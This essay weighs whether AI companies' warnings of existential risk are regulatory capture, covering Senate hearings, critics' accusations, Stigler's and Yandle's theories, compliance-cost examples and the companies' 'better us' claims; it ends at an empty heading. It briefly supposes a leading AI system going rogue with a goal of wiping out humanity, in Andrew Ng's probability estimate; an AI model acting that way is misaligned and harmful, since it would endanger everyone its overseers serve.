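# Do AI companies' warnings of existential risk serve their market position?

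## What the charge says and who makes it

Since 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have told governments that the technology their companies sell poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. They have also asked for safety rules. All three companies are frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the most capable level of the time. Critics say the warnings are good for business. They argue that a company that convinces legislators its product belongs in the same category as nuclear weapons gets rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow, and also looks responsible.

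Most critics call this regulatory capture, in which industry influence on policymakers leads to policy that goes against the public interest. Many mean the kind that the economist George Stigler described in 1971, in which incumbents (firms already established in a market) obtain a barrier to entry (a cost or rule that burdens newcomers more than incumbents). But a company that persuades a legislature not to regulate it has also captured policy. Some people who accuse the AI companies of capture are therefore complaining about rules that are too heavy, and others about rules that are too light.

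### Four claims in one accusation

The accusation contains at least four claims, and each could be true while the others are false.

1. Motive: firms warn of extinction in order to gain an advantage.
2. Effect: the rules they favour entrench them, whatever the motive.
3. Distraction: talk of extinction displaces harms that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination and deepfakes.
4. Special trustworthiness: firms present themselves as the only safe hands for the technology.

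The claim about motive is the hardest to establish, because a sincere firm and a cynical one can publish the same essay. A costly signal can help, meaning an action that would require too much sacrifice for an insincere firm to imitate. The claim about effect doesn't depend on what anyone intends. TheWrap's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* reports that Garry Tan, who runs the startup accelerator Y Combinator, said people who fear AI might be "unintentionally" helping big firms by supplying arguments for rules that only the biggest can afford to navigate.

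Distraction concerns agenda-setting, or influence over which problems and remedies policymakers discuss. Warnings could distract policymakers even if every warning were honest and every proposed rule cost the firms money. On trustworthiness, a firm may claim only that it is safer than its rivals and point to its safety framework, its own policy tying dangerous capabilities to safeguards. The much stronger claim that only firms like it can develop advanced AI safely is the one that angers critics.

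None of the four settles whether the danger is real. A roofer who warns that a roof is about to fail may be right even though he has an interest in saying so.

### From the Senate hearing to the warnings of 2026

The suspicion took its current form around a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on 16 May 2023, where Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed that the government license the most capable AI models. Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) records the three parts of his plan: a new agency that would license models above a certain scale of capability and could revoke those licences, safety standards with tests for dangerous abilities such as self-replication, and independent audits. Altman said the licences were meant for models approaching artificial general intelligence, not for the models that existed then.

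Asked what could go wrong with a new agency, Altman raised the obvious objection before anyone else did, saying it could impose a burden that a company like his could handle and a smaller one could not. He said the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, with a lighter regime for startups, open-source projects and independent researchers. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology who also favoured licensing, then added the risk of "regulatory capture", in which rules resemble greenwashing, change nothing and "keep out the little players". When Senator Cory Booker asked whether concentration in the industry was dangerous, Altman saw benefits as well as danger, since a regulator would have fewer leading companies to watch. That was about as close as he came to defending a concentrated industry. It also matters that the large firms at the hearing disagreed.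 Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted rules on particular uses of AI and resisted a new agency.

In May 2023, The Economist put the suspicion in a headline, *Why tech giants want to strangle AI with red tape*. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, published the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman signed, as did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Newspapers soon asked whether the motive was public relations or regulatory capture, and sceptics, some from Human Rights Watch, argued that scientists should address known harms. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, replied that societies can manage several risks at once. The idea for the statement came from an academic, David Krueger, then at Cambridge, and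 more than 100 professors of AI signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited computer scientists. Anyone who attributes the statement to company interest also has to explain why these academics supported it.

In October 2023 two prominent AI researchers turned the suspicion into a direct accusation. Andrew Ng, a Stanford adjunct professor who had once taught Altman, told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were creating fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open source. Business Insider quoted him calling that fear "a weapon for lobbyists", and SiliconANGLE (2023) quoted him calling proposed licensing a "massively, colossally dumb idea". On 29 October Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote in a post reproduced by DailyAI that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were "attempting to perform a regulatory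 capture of the AI industry" and that Hinton and Bengio were giving them ammunition.

The political climate had changed by May 2025, when Altman returned to the Senate for a hearing about the race with China. He stressed that ill-considered regulation must not slow American AI down (Fortune, 2025). This counts against the idea of one long campaign for licences, though it fits well enough with a company that tells each audience what it wants to hear.

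Anthropic became the main target. On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, wrote that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks was replying to an essay by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, who had described himself as "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. Clark called the attack "perplexing" (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). The investor Reid Hoffman took Anthropic's side, and Amodei rebutted the charge by aligning himself with Vice President JD Vance (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

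In the summer of 2026 the charge came back against the whole group. Within five weeks, Amodei, Altman and Hassabis had each published a plan for regulating frontier models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* pointed out in July that their companies already employ the lawyers, security teams and government-relations staff that a certification process would require, while startups and open-source developers do not. In September the same executives warned of danger to humanity and called for a slower pace. In *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, which ran in the Los Angeles Times, Associated Press reporters asked what the executives stood to gain. Part of the answer was timing, since both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public and US midterm elections were near. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data firm PitchBook, described a "moat" that needs no regulation,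 in which a company with a reputation as the safest bet attracts investors, chipmakers and suppliers of computing power while smaller competitors go without. An Anthropic spokesperson answered that the company had been asking for regulation for years, and an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to OpenAI's recent pause in training its most advanced models.

### Critical scholars and civil society

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, sorted the argument over AI risk into three camps by reading one manifesto-like text from each. One camp warns of extinction, another wants to accelerate AI development, and the third, the critical scholars, rejects speculative futures and points to surveillance, exploited labour and racial bias. One text per camp is a small sample, but the division matches how these people argue in public. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru objects that talk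 of AI as an agent in its own right comes from the "same people who have poured billions of dollars into these companies". The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, in a 2025 book, reject both the doomsayers and the boosters for treating AI as a single autonomous force. Such criticism easily leads to the suspicion that warnings also serve as advertising, since saying a product might destroy the world implies that it works.

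The most developed recent version comes from AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that investigates automated decision-making. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, begins in December 1953, when cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss scientific findings that might lead the government to curb smoking. They chose to ask for more evidence instead of disputing the findings directly. "More research is needed" became the reply to regulation in one industry after another. Kayser-Bril finds the same reply in a 2026 trial over addictive design, where experts for Meta and YouTube argued that the evidence against the products was too weak. He argues that AI executives do something new by shifting attention to potential threats instead of disputing the evidence on current harm. Even the nuclear industry, which has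 had real catastrophes, always played down its risks.

Kayser-Bril notes that Elon Musk and other executives demanded a moratorium in March 2023, asking developers to stop building new language models for a time, and that none of these executives kept to it. Legislators at the time were discussing discrimination, polluted information and deepfakes, and the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, which he says threatened profits. He argues that talk of future catastrophe could make those problems look small and let the companies claim that only they could harness what they had made. Kayser-Bril sees a precedent in 2013, when Musk promoted the hyperloop, a transport system that existed only in theory, in what Kayser-Bril says was an attempt to block a high-speed railway in California.

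To show that the warnings had an effect, Kayser-Bril points out that US government papers from 2016 and European Commission papers from 2021 do not list societal collapse among the risks of AI. But in September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the words of the May statement, praised the American companies' voluntary rules seconds later, and within months was pushing to weaken much of the AI Act. Kayser-Bril does not think the executives planned this in a secret meeting. He thinks it more likely that they noticed the story worked, and that politicians and journalists found it easier to relate to than statistical bias.

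The sequence shows that von der Leyen adopted the companies' wording. It suggests, but does not show, that the wording weakened the law, and she may have had other reasons. The moratorium is also poor evidence against the firms at the centre of the charge, since Musk is the only signatory Kayser-Bril names, and the statement that Altman and Amodei signed in May did not ask for a pause. The nuclear comparison is consistent with two explanations. If no earlier industry found it profitable to publicise its own catastrophes, the AI companies may have found a new tactic, or they may be saying what they believe.

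Groups like AlgorithmWatch don't sell AI models, so they are somewhat removed from the companies' commercial interests. But they compete for attention and legislators' time with the people who warn of extinction.

### Open-source developers and investors

Ng, in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, told the Senate's AI Insight Forum that large companies hype fear to obtain licensing or reporting requirements that would "pull up the ladder" behind them. Such requirements would threaten open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. He compared regulating models by size to regulating electric motors by horsepower. Both strong and weak motors can go into a dangerous medical device, so he argued that the law should regulate the device.

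Ng's inference about motive rests partly on a second argument, that the danger is close to zero. He multiplied three guesses for the next hundred years to get one in ten million: a 0.1% chance that a leading system goes rogue with a goal that involves wiping out humanity, a 1% chance that other systems fail to stop it, and a 1% chance that it gains the means to do so. Ng called the calculation hypothetical and its assumptions debatable. Someone who accepts the result has more reason to look for another explanation of the warnings, with commercial interest an obvious candidate, than someone who puts the first probability at 10%. Ng grants that some of the people who give the warnings are sincere.

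LeCun attributed the calls for regulation partly to a "superiority complex" among companies that think only they can be trusted to develop AI safely, as The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown* reported. The investor Bill Gurley told an audience in September 2023 that incumbents were disparaging open source because "it's their biggest threat", according to Fortune (2023). OpenAI had given his claim some support when it explained why it no longer published its models, admitting that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" (Fortune, 2023).

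These accusers also have stakes. Ng runs AI Fund, which invests in AI startups, and he mentioned one of its companies in the same letter in The Batch (2023) in which he accused others of having a financial incentive to spread fear. Meta stood to gain if its open Llama models became a common platform, much as Google gained from Android, according to The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future*. The article defends LeCun on the ground that a researcher of his standing could choose his employer, so his views are probably his own. That defense is fair, and it applies equally to a sought-after researcher who chose Anthropic. Not all critics of Big Tech side with open source. The Center for Humane Technology, a longtime critic of Meta, thought it irresponsible to release such models without guardrails, Fortune (2023) reported in December.

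### Opponents of regulation on the American right

Conservatives took up the argument quickly. After President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023, a blog post from the Federalist Society, a conservative legal organisation, repeated LeCun's warning that industry leaders were shaping the rules to keep the field for themselves. Sacks added the complaint about state laws. *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025) noted that he is a venture capitalist as well as an official. Venture capitalists invest in startups. By September 2026 Sacks was blaming calls for a slowdown on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", and President Trump had dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "hoax" designed to help China. The administration has an interest here too, because AI investment has driven much of recent US growth.

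The government has acted less dismissively than it has spoken. According to Axios, officials intervened twice in the summer of 2026 to restrict or delay new models, first Anthropic's and then OpenAI's, because they feared cyberattacks. In both cases the government acted on warnings about frontier models, though not on warnings of extinction.

### Safety advocates who distrust the companies

The last group believes the danger is real and thinks the companies are exploiting it anyway. In a text that Oldenburg and Papyshev analyse, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants AI development halted or strictly controlled, says the laboratories are not approaching the problem "in an effective and serious way". Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety and now leads an advocacy organisation, told the Associated Press that the companies' talk in September 2026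 was a way to "dissipate and redirect" the political will that had built up. His organisation depends on the public taking the risk seriously, so he has an interest in the subject but little reason to discredit the warnings themselves.

Ng fears that the companies will get strict licensing, while Kokotajlo fears almost the reverse, that they will get away with promises. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, said in the same Los Angeles Times article that attention had returned to extinction while militaries already use AI systems to kill people. Conrad Stosz, a former head of the US government's AI testing center, now works for a third-party evaluator, an outside organisation that tests companies' models or practices. He observed that the companies were not asking for more oversight from the center. They proposed to set their own auditing terms and pick their own evaluators.

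## What economic theory predicts

Critics who accuse AI companies of regulatory capture rely on George Stigler's argument in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries acquire regulation for their own benefit. Stigler began with the power to coerce, which governments have and private citizens don't. A government can tax people and forbid them to enter a trade, and an industry that gets to direct this power can earn more than it could by competing.

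### Why an industry would ask for rules

Stigler listed four things an industry might want from the state: subsidies, control over the entry of rivals, measures that hold back substitute products, and help in fixing prices. The drawback of a cash subsidy is that new firms would enter the industry to claim a share. He used this to explain US quotas on imported oil, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. The industry would have been equally happy with $2.5 billion in cash if refiners had not had to share it with every newcomer. Stigler concluded that any industry with enough political power will try to control entry. He gave the example of the federal board that regulated airlines, which had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

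Voters put up with this because each of them loses too little from oil quotas for learning about them to be worth the effort. Refiners, however, have every reason to follow the quotas closely. ProMarket (2021) traces this part of the argument to the economist Mancur Olson, who held that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. A licence for frontier AI fits this pattern quite well, because a few developers would gain a great deal while their customers would each pay slightly more.

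But the same article gives reasons to doubt that AI companies would find a licence easy to get. Stigler expected an industry to struggle to obtain licensing when the people it would hurt could organise too. Veterinarians, whose customers were mostly livestock farmers, obtained licensing later in states with a lot of livestock. Those who would lose from AI licensing include Meta and the large venture capital firms, which are at least as well organised as livestock farmers. Stigler also noticed that occupations with a national market, such as engineering and college teaching, had no licences or only partial ones, because an employer facing high salaries in one state could recruit in another. Similarly, if an American AI licence didn't cover foreign models, customers facing high prices could switch to those models.

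Stigler also found that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. Under the original oil import quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of their daily input and the largest only 3.8%. We should therefore expect an AI law to treat small developers leniently whatever the large ones wanted, so an exemption for small developers is weak evidence of the large developers' intentions.

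Stigler's evidence only weakly supported his conclusion. When he tested his ideas on the licensing of 11 occupations, more than half of the estimated effects were statistically insignificant, and he called the results "not robust". A later essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among five weaknesses of Stigler's article. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the article never used the phrase "regulatory capture". Sam Peltzman, another economist in the same tradition, holds a less absolute view. He accepts that a rule can make people safer and still reduce competition, as summarised in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Large drug companies can afford the trials that prove a medicine safe and effective far more easily than small ones can, and the costs of the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010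 led many smaller banks to exit. A critic of an AI safety rule therefore has to show both that it hurts small companies and that the added safety isn't worth the lost competition.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

Stigler explained what industries want from regulation, but he said less about why the public so often wants the same rules. Bruce Yandle, an economist who later became executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, came across the problem in 1976, when he took a government job reviewing proposed regulations. He expected to teach regulators some economics. To his surprise, industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules, and a few feared he would succeed in removing them.

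In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Yandle explained this with laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support the laws on moral grounds, which gives politicians a respectable reason to vote for them. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support the laws because they profit when their legal competitors close for the day. According to Yandle, this works best when the supposed solution to an "overarching public concern" also moves money from one group to another. Sixteen years later, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle called his theory "perhaps novel but crude".

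In June 2023, the investor Marc Andreessen applied the "Baptists and bootleggers" theory to AI safety in a section of an essay arguing that AI would not kill us (Andreessen, 2023). SiliconANGLE reported that his Baptists were the people spreading a moral panic about AI and his bootleggers were the people taking advantage of it. A month later, Confino (2023) reported in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies' that want to regulate* that Andreessen counted the big companies that favoured regulation among the bootleggers. His venture capital firm, a16z, has since repeated the argument in *The Precautionary Empire*, which divides advocacy groups into idealists who think they are protecting the public and opportunists who know they are protecting market share.

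Andreessen's firm invests in startups that would have to obey the rules, and it runs a political programme on their behalf. Yandle wrote that regulation is relief for some people and a burden for others, and that removing it reverses the roles. His theory therefore predicts that the campaign against AI rules also has bootleggers, such as investors in startups, and Baptists, such as researchers who believe on principle that anyone should be able to study and modify a model.

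In Yandle's example, the Baptists and the bootleggers were different people, but in AI the same person can warn of a danger and stand to profit from the rules meant to prevent it. Sam Altman, for example, signed the extinction statement while running OpenAI. The R Street Institute, a think tank that prefers private governance to public regulation, accepts that such alliances "need not be cynical", since people in an industry may share the advocates' fears. It thinks their sincerity hardly matters, because the costs of the resulting rules fall most heavily on small firms and newcomers either way.

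R Street also explains why AI developers might want protection from competition now. Quality-adjusted prices for generative AI have fallen by about 80% since 2023, and the technical lead has passed back and forth among five or six companies, with about ten more close behind. A company that can't stay ahead by building better models might try to do so through legislation. This is a good reason to expect companies to seek protective laws, but it isn't evidence that any particular proposal is an attempt to do so.

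R Street would rather rely on standards bodies, insurers and the equivalent of credit-rating agencies than on safety legislation, which it says creates openings for capture whatever the size of the risk. It is right about that, but whether its alternative would work depends heavily on the size of the risk, because an insurer can't pay claims after an extinction. Credit-rating agencies are also an awkward model, since issuers of mortgage securities paid for the top ratings that so many of those securities carried before 2008.

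### What it takes to show capture

Ernesto Dal Bó's review *Regulatory Capture* (2006) distinguishes two meanings of capture. In the narrow sense, a regulated monopoly manipulates the agency that is supposed to control it. In the broad sense, capture is any process through which special interests affect what the state does. The broad sense includes both Altman's lobbying and Andreessen's, but it requires only influence, so capture in this sense does not prove that the public has suffered.

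Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), ask for more. On their definition, regulation has to move repeatedly or consistently away from the public interest and towards the interests of the industry, and the industry's own intentions and actions have to bring this about. Someone who alleges capture should therefore do three things:

1. give an account of the public interest that others can challenge;
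2. show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted;
3. show that the industry meant to cause this and did enough to have plausibly caused it.

Carpenter and Moss also separate strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, where the rules still do more good than harm. Their account of capture includes cases where an industry weakens the rules that bind it, which Carpenter calls corrosive capture.

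The first of these requirements is the hardest to apply to AI. Andrew Ng, who thinks the danger is close to zero, will see almost any licensing regime as a departure from the public interest. Someone who puts the risk at 10% may think the same of voluntary audits. They could agree on all the facts about who lobbied whom and still disagree about whether capture had occurred.

In *AI safety and regulatory capture* (AI & Society, August 2025), the philosopher Thomas Metcalf argues that AI safety has "enormous potential" for capture, which he defines as powerful organisations using regulation to enrich themselves unjustly. He notes that researchers, politicians and the public all support safety rules, and says few authors have described the problem of capture in any detail. He describes the injustices that captured rules could cause and criticises several proposals for preventing them.

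There are good reasons to share his worry. R Street points out that legislators depend on AI companies to explain their complex systems, which gives the companies a chance to shape the legal definitions that determine who has to comply. Large firms have already paid for their lobbying operations, while startups that don't exist yet can't lobby. Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, describes a race between policymakers and an industry that becomes a stronger interest group as it grows. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, agrees that companies like Google and Facebook are likely to shape the rules meant to constrain them, and concludes that legislatures should mostly leave new technology to existing law. I think Callander's race is instead a reason to regulate sooner, at least if some regulation is coming eventually, because legislators who wait will face a more powerful industry.

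These arguments concern how easily companies could capture AI rules, but they aren't evidence that companies have done so. An industry that knows far more than its regulator can use that advantage to get rules that are too weak, as well as rules that burden its rivals.

### Which rivals a rule would hurt

A law can create a barrier to entry if complying with it costs the same for small companies as for large ones. Suppose a law requires tests, reports and security measures that cost each company it covers $20 million a year. That is 0.03% of revenue for a company with $65 billion in annual revenue, and 3.3% for one with $600 million. Without an exemption, a startup with $5 million in revenue would have to spend four times its revenue to comply.

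Now suppose that the law exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue, as some recent state laws do in some form. The startup pays nothing. The heaviest burden, 4% of revenue, falls on a company that has just passed that threshold, and a company with $495 million has a reason to put off growing. Such a law therefore hurts medium-sized companies that might soon compete with the leaders, rather than the people training models in a garage whom much of the rhetoric is about. Legislators could reduce this effect by phasing the duties in as revenue rises.

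The cost of compliance may also be better compared with the cost of entering the market than with revenue. If a company needs $1 billion worth of computing power to train a competitive model, compliance adds only 2% to that, so the computing bill would be a much bigger barrier to entry than the law.

The choice of threshold affects which rivals bear the cost of regulation. A laboratory that has raised billions but sold nothing falls below any revenue threshold. It would probably be covered by a Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposal to apply duties to developers whose yearly spending on AI research or computing power passes a certain level. An open-weight developer that gives its models away might also escape a revenue threshold, unless it belongs to a company the size of Meta, for which $20 million is trivial. A threshold based on the computing power used to train a model would treat the laboratory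 and the open-weight developer alike.

Audits are closest to the $20 million example because much of the work is the same however many customers a company has. Licences can harm a newcomer more because it has to wait for approval, which the regulator can also refuse. A startup that spends $30 million a month and waits six months spends $180 million in that time, nine times the yearly compliance cost, while established companies go on selling the models they already have. Licensing is the kind of rule Stigler had in mind, and the kind Altman proposed for the leading developers in 2023.

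*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) examines registration for frontier models, which in its simplest form only requires developers to tell the government who they are and what they have built. It also examines regulatory markets, where private regulators compete to oversee companies under government supervision. Competition among these regulators could lower costs for small developers, but companies that choose their own regulator may prefer a lenient one.

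Under liability rules, a company pays little in advance and then pays for the harm its product does. Dickinson prefers roughly this approach, since general tort law requires no new statute that large companies could shape. Liability threatens companies with large assets most, because a startup with few assets can go bankrupt and leave its victims unpaid, while a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars cannot do so as easily. An incumbent that wanted only to burden its rivals would therefore usually prefer licensing to liability. The exceptions are liability laws that require expensive insurance or make open-weight developers responsible for whatever strangers do with their models.

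A large developer can also try to pass the duties on to its customers. *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* analyzes a theoretical case in which one company produces a general-purpose model and another adapts it for a particular field. In this case, weak rules aimed mainly at the second company can lead to less investment in safety than no rules at all, while well-chosen rules for both companies can leave both better off. A company's profit from a rule is therefore not enough to show regulatory capture, since the same rule can also make its product safer.

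### How to tell concern from strategy

Sincere concern and commercial strategy could each explain the companies' warnings, but they predict different behaviour in some areas. The table lists these predictions and the main reason each test could mislead.

| Behaviour | If the firm is sincerely concerned | If the firm is pursuing an advantage | Why the test could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private lobbying | It asks for the same things in private as in public, including rules that cost it money | It praises regulation in public and weakens its own duties in private | A sincere firm may oppose a badly drafted bill |
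| Preferred thresholds | They follow the danger and cover the firm itself first | They reach down to its challengers, or leave the firm a way out | A threshold that spares small firms also wins votes |
| Liability | It accepts responsibility for serious harm from its own models | It seeks caps and exemptions, or shifts responsibility to customers | A rich firm may accept liability that its rivals can't insure against |
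| Costly signals | It gives up revenue or time even when rivals don't follow | It makes cheap promises, or promises that depend on rivals | A delay can also improve its reputation or avoid a lawsuit |

Public warnings are missing from the table because both explanations predict them. A simple piece of probability shows why that makes them useless as evidence of motive. Start with the odds that a company is acting strategically rather than sincerely, before seeing what it does. Then multiply them by the likelihood ratio:

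*likelihood ratio = probability of the behaviour if strategic ÷ probability of the behaviour if sincere*

Suppose, using made-up percentages, that strategic and sincere companies are each 80% likely to warn of extinction. A warning then doesn't help us tell which kind of company we are looking at. Suppose the company also lobbies in private against a duty it endorses in public, as 60% of strategic companies and 15% of sincere ones would. This is four times as likely from a strategic company, so someone who began with even odds should now think it 80% likely that the company is acting strategically. If the company then withdraws a profitable product that its rivals go on selling, as 5% of strategic companies and 20% of sincere ones would, the odds return to even, assuming the two actions are independent evidence. Someone who looked only at the lobbying, or only at the withdrawn product, could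 therefore become too confident.

By the same arithmetic, if a company's warnings are evidence of strategy, its silence must be at least weak evidence against strategy. This rules out a common argument, in which a critic treats a company's warnings as strategic but would have accused the same company of hiding the danger if it had stayed silent. To use either warnings or silence as evidence, the critic would need to explain beforehand when a self-interested industry will deny a danger and when it will advertise one.

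A company can warn of existential risk out of both concern and commercial strategy. It employs researchers who joined because they feared AI, lobbyists whose job is to advance its interests, and executives who may have trouble separating the two motives. Sincere concern is also commercially useful if it helps recruit talented people who share it. When the same action serves both safety and profit, there may be no clear answer as to which motive caused it. Cases where the two require different actions are more informative, so all four rows of the table try to focus on them.

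Knowing a company's motive for warning about AI would not settle whether AI is dangerous. Suppose someone thinks there is a 5% chance of catastrophe, then learns that a company would have warned of one whether or not the danger was real. The warning gives them no information, so their estimate should stay at 5%. A selfish motive would be a reason to lower the estimate only if companies were more likely to warn when there was no danger, though some critics treat the motive alone as a reason. The same reasoning applies to reassurance from investors who would profit from a lack of rules. In both cases, evidence about the danger has to come from elsewhere, such as tests of the models or the arguments of people with no financial stake.

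## What the companies say about their own role

AI companies make claims of varying strength about themselves. The weakest is "we are careful". A bolder one is "better us than a less careful rival", which implies that others could build advanced AI but would probably do it worse. The boldest, which LeCun attributed to a "superiority complex", is that only firms like theirs can build it safely. The first two claims are common in the companies' emails, founding documents and filings, but the third is much harder to find.

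### OpenAI's early emails and its Charter

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind the year before. Altman suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would give its technology to the world through a nonprofit and give its staff startup-like pay if it worked. The email later became an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

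This is the "better us" claim, and Altman gave no reason to think he would be more careful than Google. But he promised that the project would comply with all regulation and "aggressively support" it. He had no AI company to protect at the time, eight years before he asked the Senate for licences, so the promise is slight evidence against the idea that OpenAI supported regulation to keep rivals out. However, he was also trying to win over a rich man who had already publicly called for oversight of AI.

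Two years later, OpenAI's founders used the same argument against each other. Musk wanted control of a planned for-profit company, and in September 2017 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, wrote to him and Altman to object. Musk was afraid that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind could use advanced AI to create a dictatorship. Sutskever shared that fear, and said it was therefore a bad idea to set up a company in which Musk could become the dictator. He also told Altman that he didn't understand why the CEO title mattered so much to him. Sutskever had founded the laboratory with both men and still couldn't tell how much of their behaviour was ambition, so outsiders reading the emails a decade later are unlikely to be able to tell either.

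OpenAI's Charter, published in April 2018, is the clearest evidence against the strong claim. OpenAI worried that late-stage development would become a race with no time for precautions. It promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence first, and to start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of that project succeeding within two years. A company that thought nobody else could be trusted would have no reason to promise this.

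OpenAI may never have to keep its promise to stop competing and help a safety-conscious rival, though. It decides which rivals qualify, and a company founded on distrust of its rivals will seldom find one that does. OpenAI also argued in the Charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because advocacy alone would not be enough. That gave it a reason to keep competing until it judged that a rival qualified.

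### Anthropic's founding rationale

Dario Amodei left OpenAI in December 2020, and 14 other researchers eventually joined him at Anthropic. Contrary Research quotes him on the two beliefs they shared: that models would keep getting better with more computing power, and that computing power alone would not teach a model its values. In May 2021 the new company raised $124 million to develop AI that people could better understand and control, according to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street*. This aim described only Anthropic's own caution, but it implied a comparison with OpenAI, which the founders had just left.

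Anthropic made the comparison more openly in *Core Views on AI Safety*, a March 2023 essay. It argued that some safety research requires the most capable models, so the world needs an institution that can build them and puts safety first. The company said it had finished a first version of its chatbot Claude in spring 2022 but had not released it, partly to avoid speeding up AI progress. If it turned out that nobody could make advanced AI safe, Anthropic wrote, its job would be to gather the evidence and warn the world's institutions so that they could stop dangerous systems from being built. That is hard to reconcile with the strong claim, since a company can't be the only one that can safely build something it says nobody should build.

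The plainest statement of "better us" is in the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026. Anthropic calls its position a calculated bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier than to leave it to others. This wording covers any developer focused on safety, not only Anthropic. In an October 2025 statement, Amodei had repeated the weaker claim and added that there were products Anthropic would not build and risks it would not take "even if they would make money".

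Employees may believe something stronger than what the company publishes. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that its staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first". According to Fortune (2026), he attributed this to a theory that no rival would act as responsibly as Anthropic, so Anthropic had the best chance of working out how to build very powerful AI safely. Under this theory, Anthropic is the best company for the task rather than the only one, but that small difference may not matter much to someone deciding whether to slow down.

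### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind has mostly made the "we are careful" argument. In a 2023 interview with Time, Hassabis advised against moving fast and breaking things. In February 2025, when Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons, he and a colleague wrote that democracies should lead in AI development, which is the "better us" argument applied to a group of countries instead of a company.

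In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg argued that Meta's method, releasing open-weight models, would be safer than the alternatives because more people could inspect the models and large institutions with more computing power could keep bad actors in check. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to release. Musk founded xAI in 2023 after saying that an AI devoted to understanding the universe "might be the best path to safety", since it would find humans too interesting to wipe out. If Anthropic's statements amount to a claim of special trustworthiness, so do these, though Musk offered much less support for his.

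### The "better us" argument

Five premises support the argument:

1. Someone will build advanced AI whether or not we do.
2. The character of the company that leads will affect how dangerous the result is.
3. We are more careful than the companies that would lead without us.
4. We will stay careful when caution becomes expensive.
5. Our care reduces the danger by more than our competing increases it.

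The usual objection is that every competitor can say the same. Altman and Musk distrusted Google and founded OpenAI. Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic, and Musk fell out with OpenAI and founded xAI. Each new company strengthened the first premise for the next by adding another group that would build the technology regardless. The third premise can't be true of all of them, since they can't each be more careful than the rest. A sincere founder will find it hard to notice that he is the one who is wrong.

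Most of the disagreement is about the fifth premise, which can be illustrated with made-up numbers. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% when an ordinary company leads and 15% when a careful one does, and that one more competitor makes everybody hurry, adding two percentage points whoever leads. A careful company with a 25% chance of taking the lead would then raise the overall risk from 20% to 20.75% by entering. It would lower the risk only if its chance of leading were above 40%, which can be true of at most two companies.

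But a company can be useful without leading. If it developed a safety practice that its rivals copied, and this lowered every company's risk by one percentage point, the total in the example would fall to 19.75% and entering would be worthwhile. Anthropic hopes for this effect when it talks about a "race to the top". A sixth competitor may also speed up the race less than a second did. The argument for staying in the race is likewise stronger than the argument for joining it, because the others would keep going if a company quit now. OpenAI had a weaker case for joining in 2015, when by Altman's account there was one leader to worry about.

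A company can make this argument in good faith, but it is very convenient, because it gives a company that fears AI and one that wants market share the same reason to build the best model.

### What Anthropic told investors

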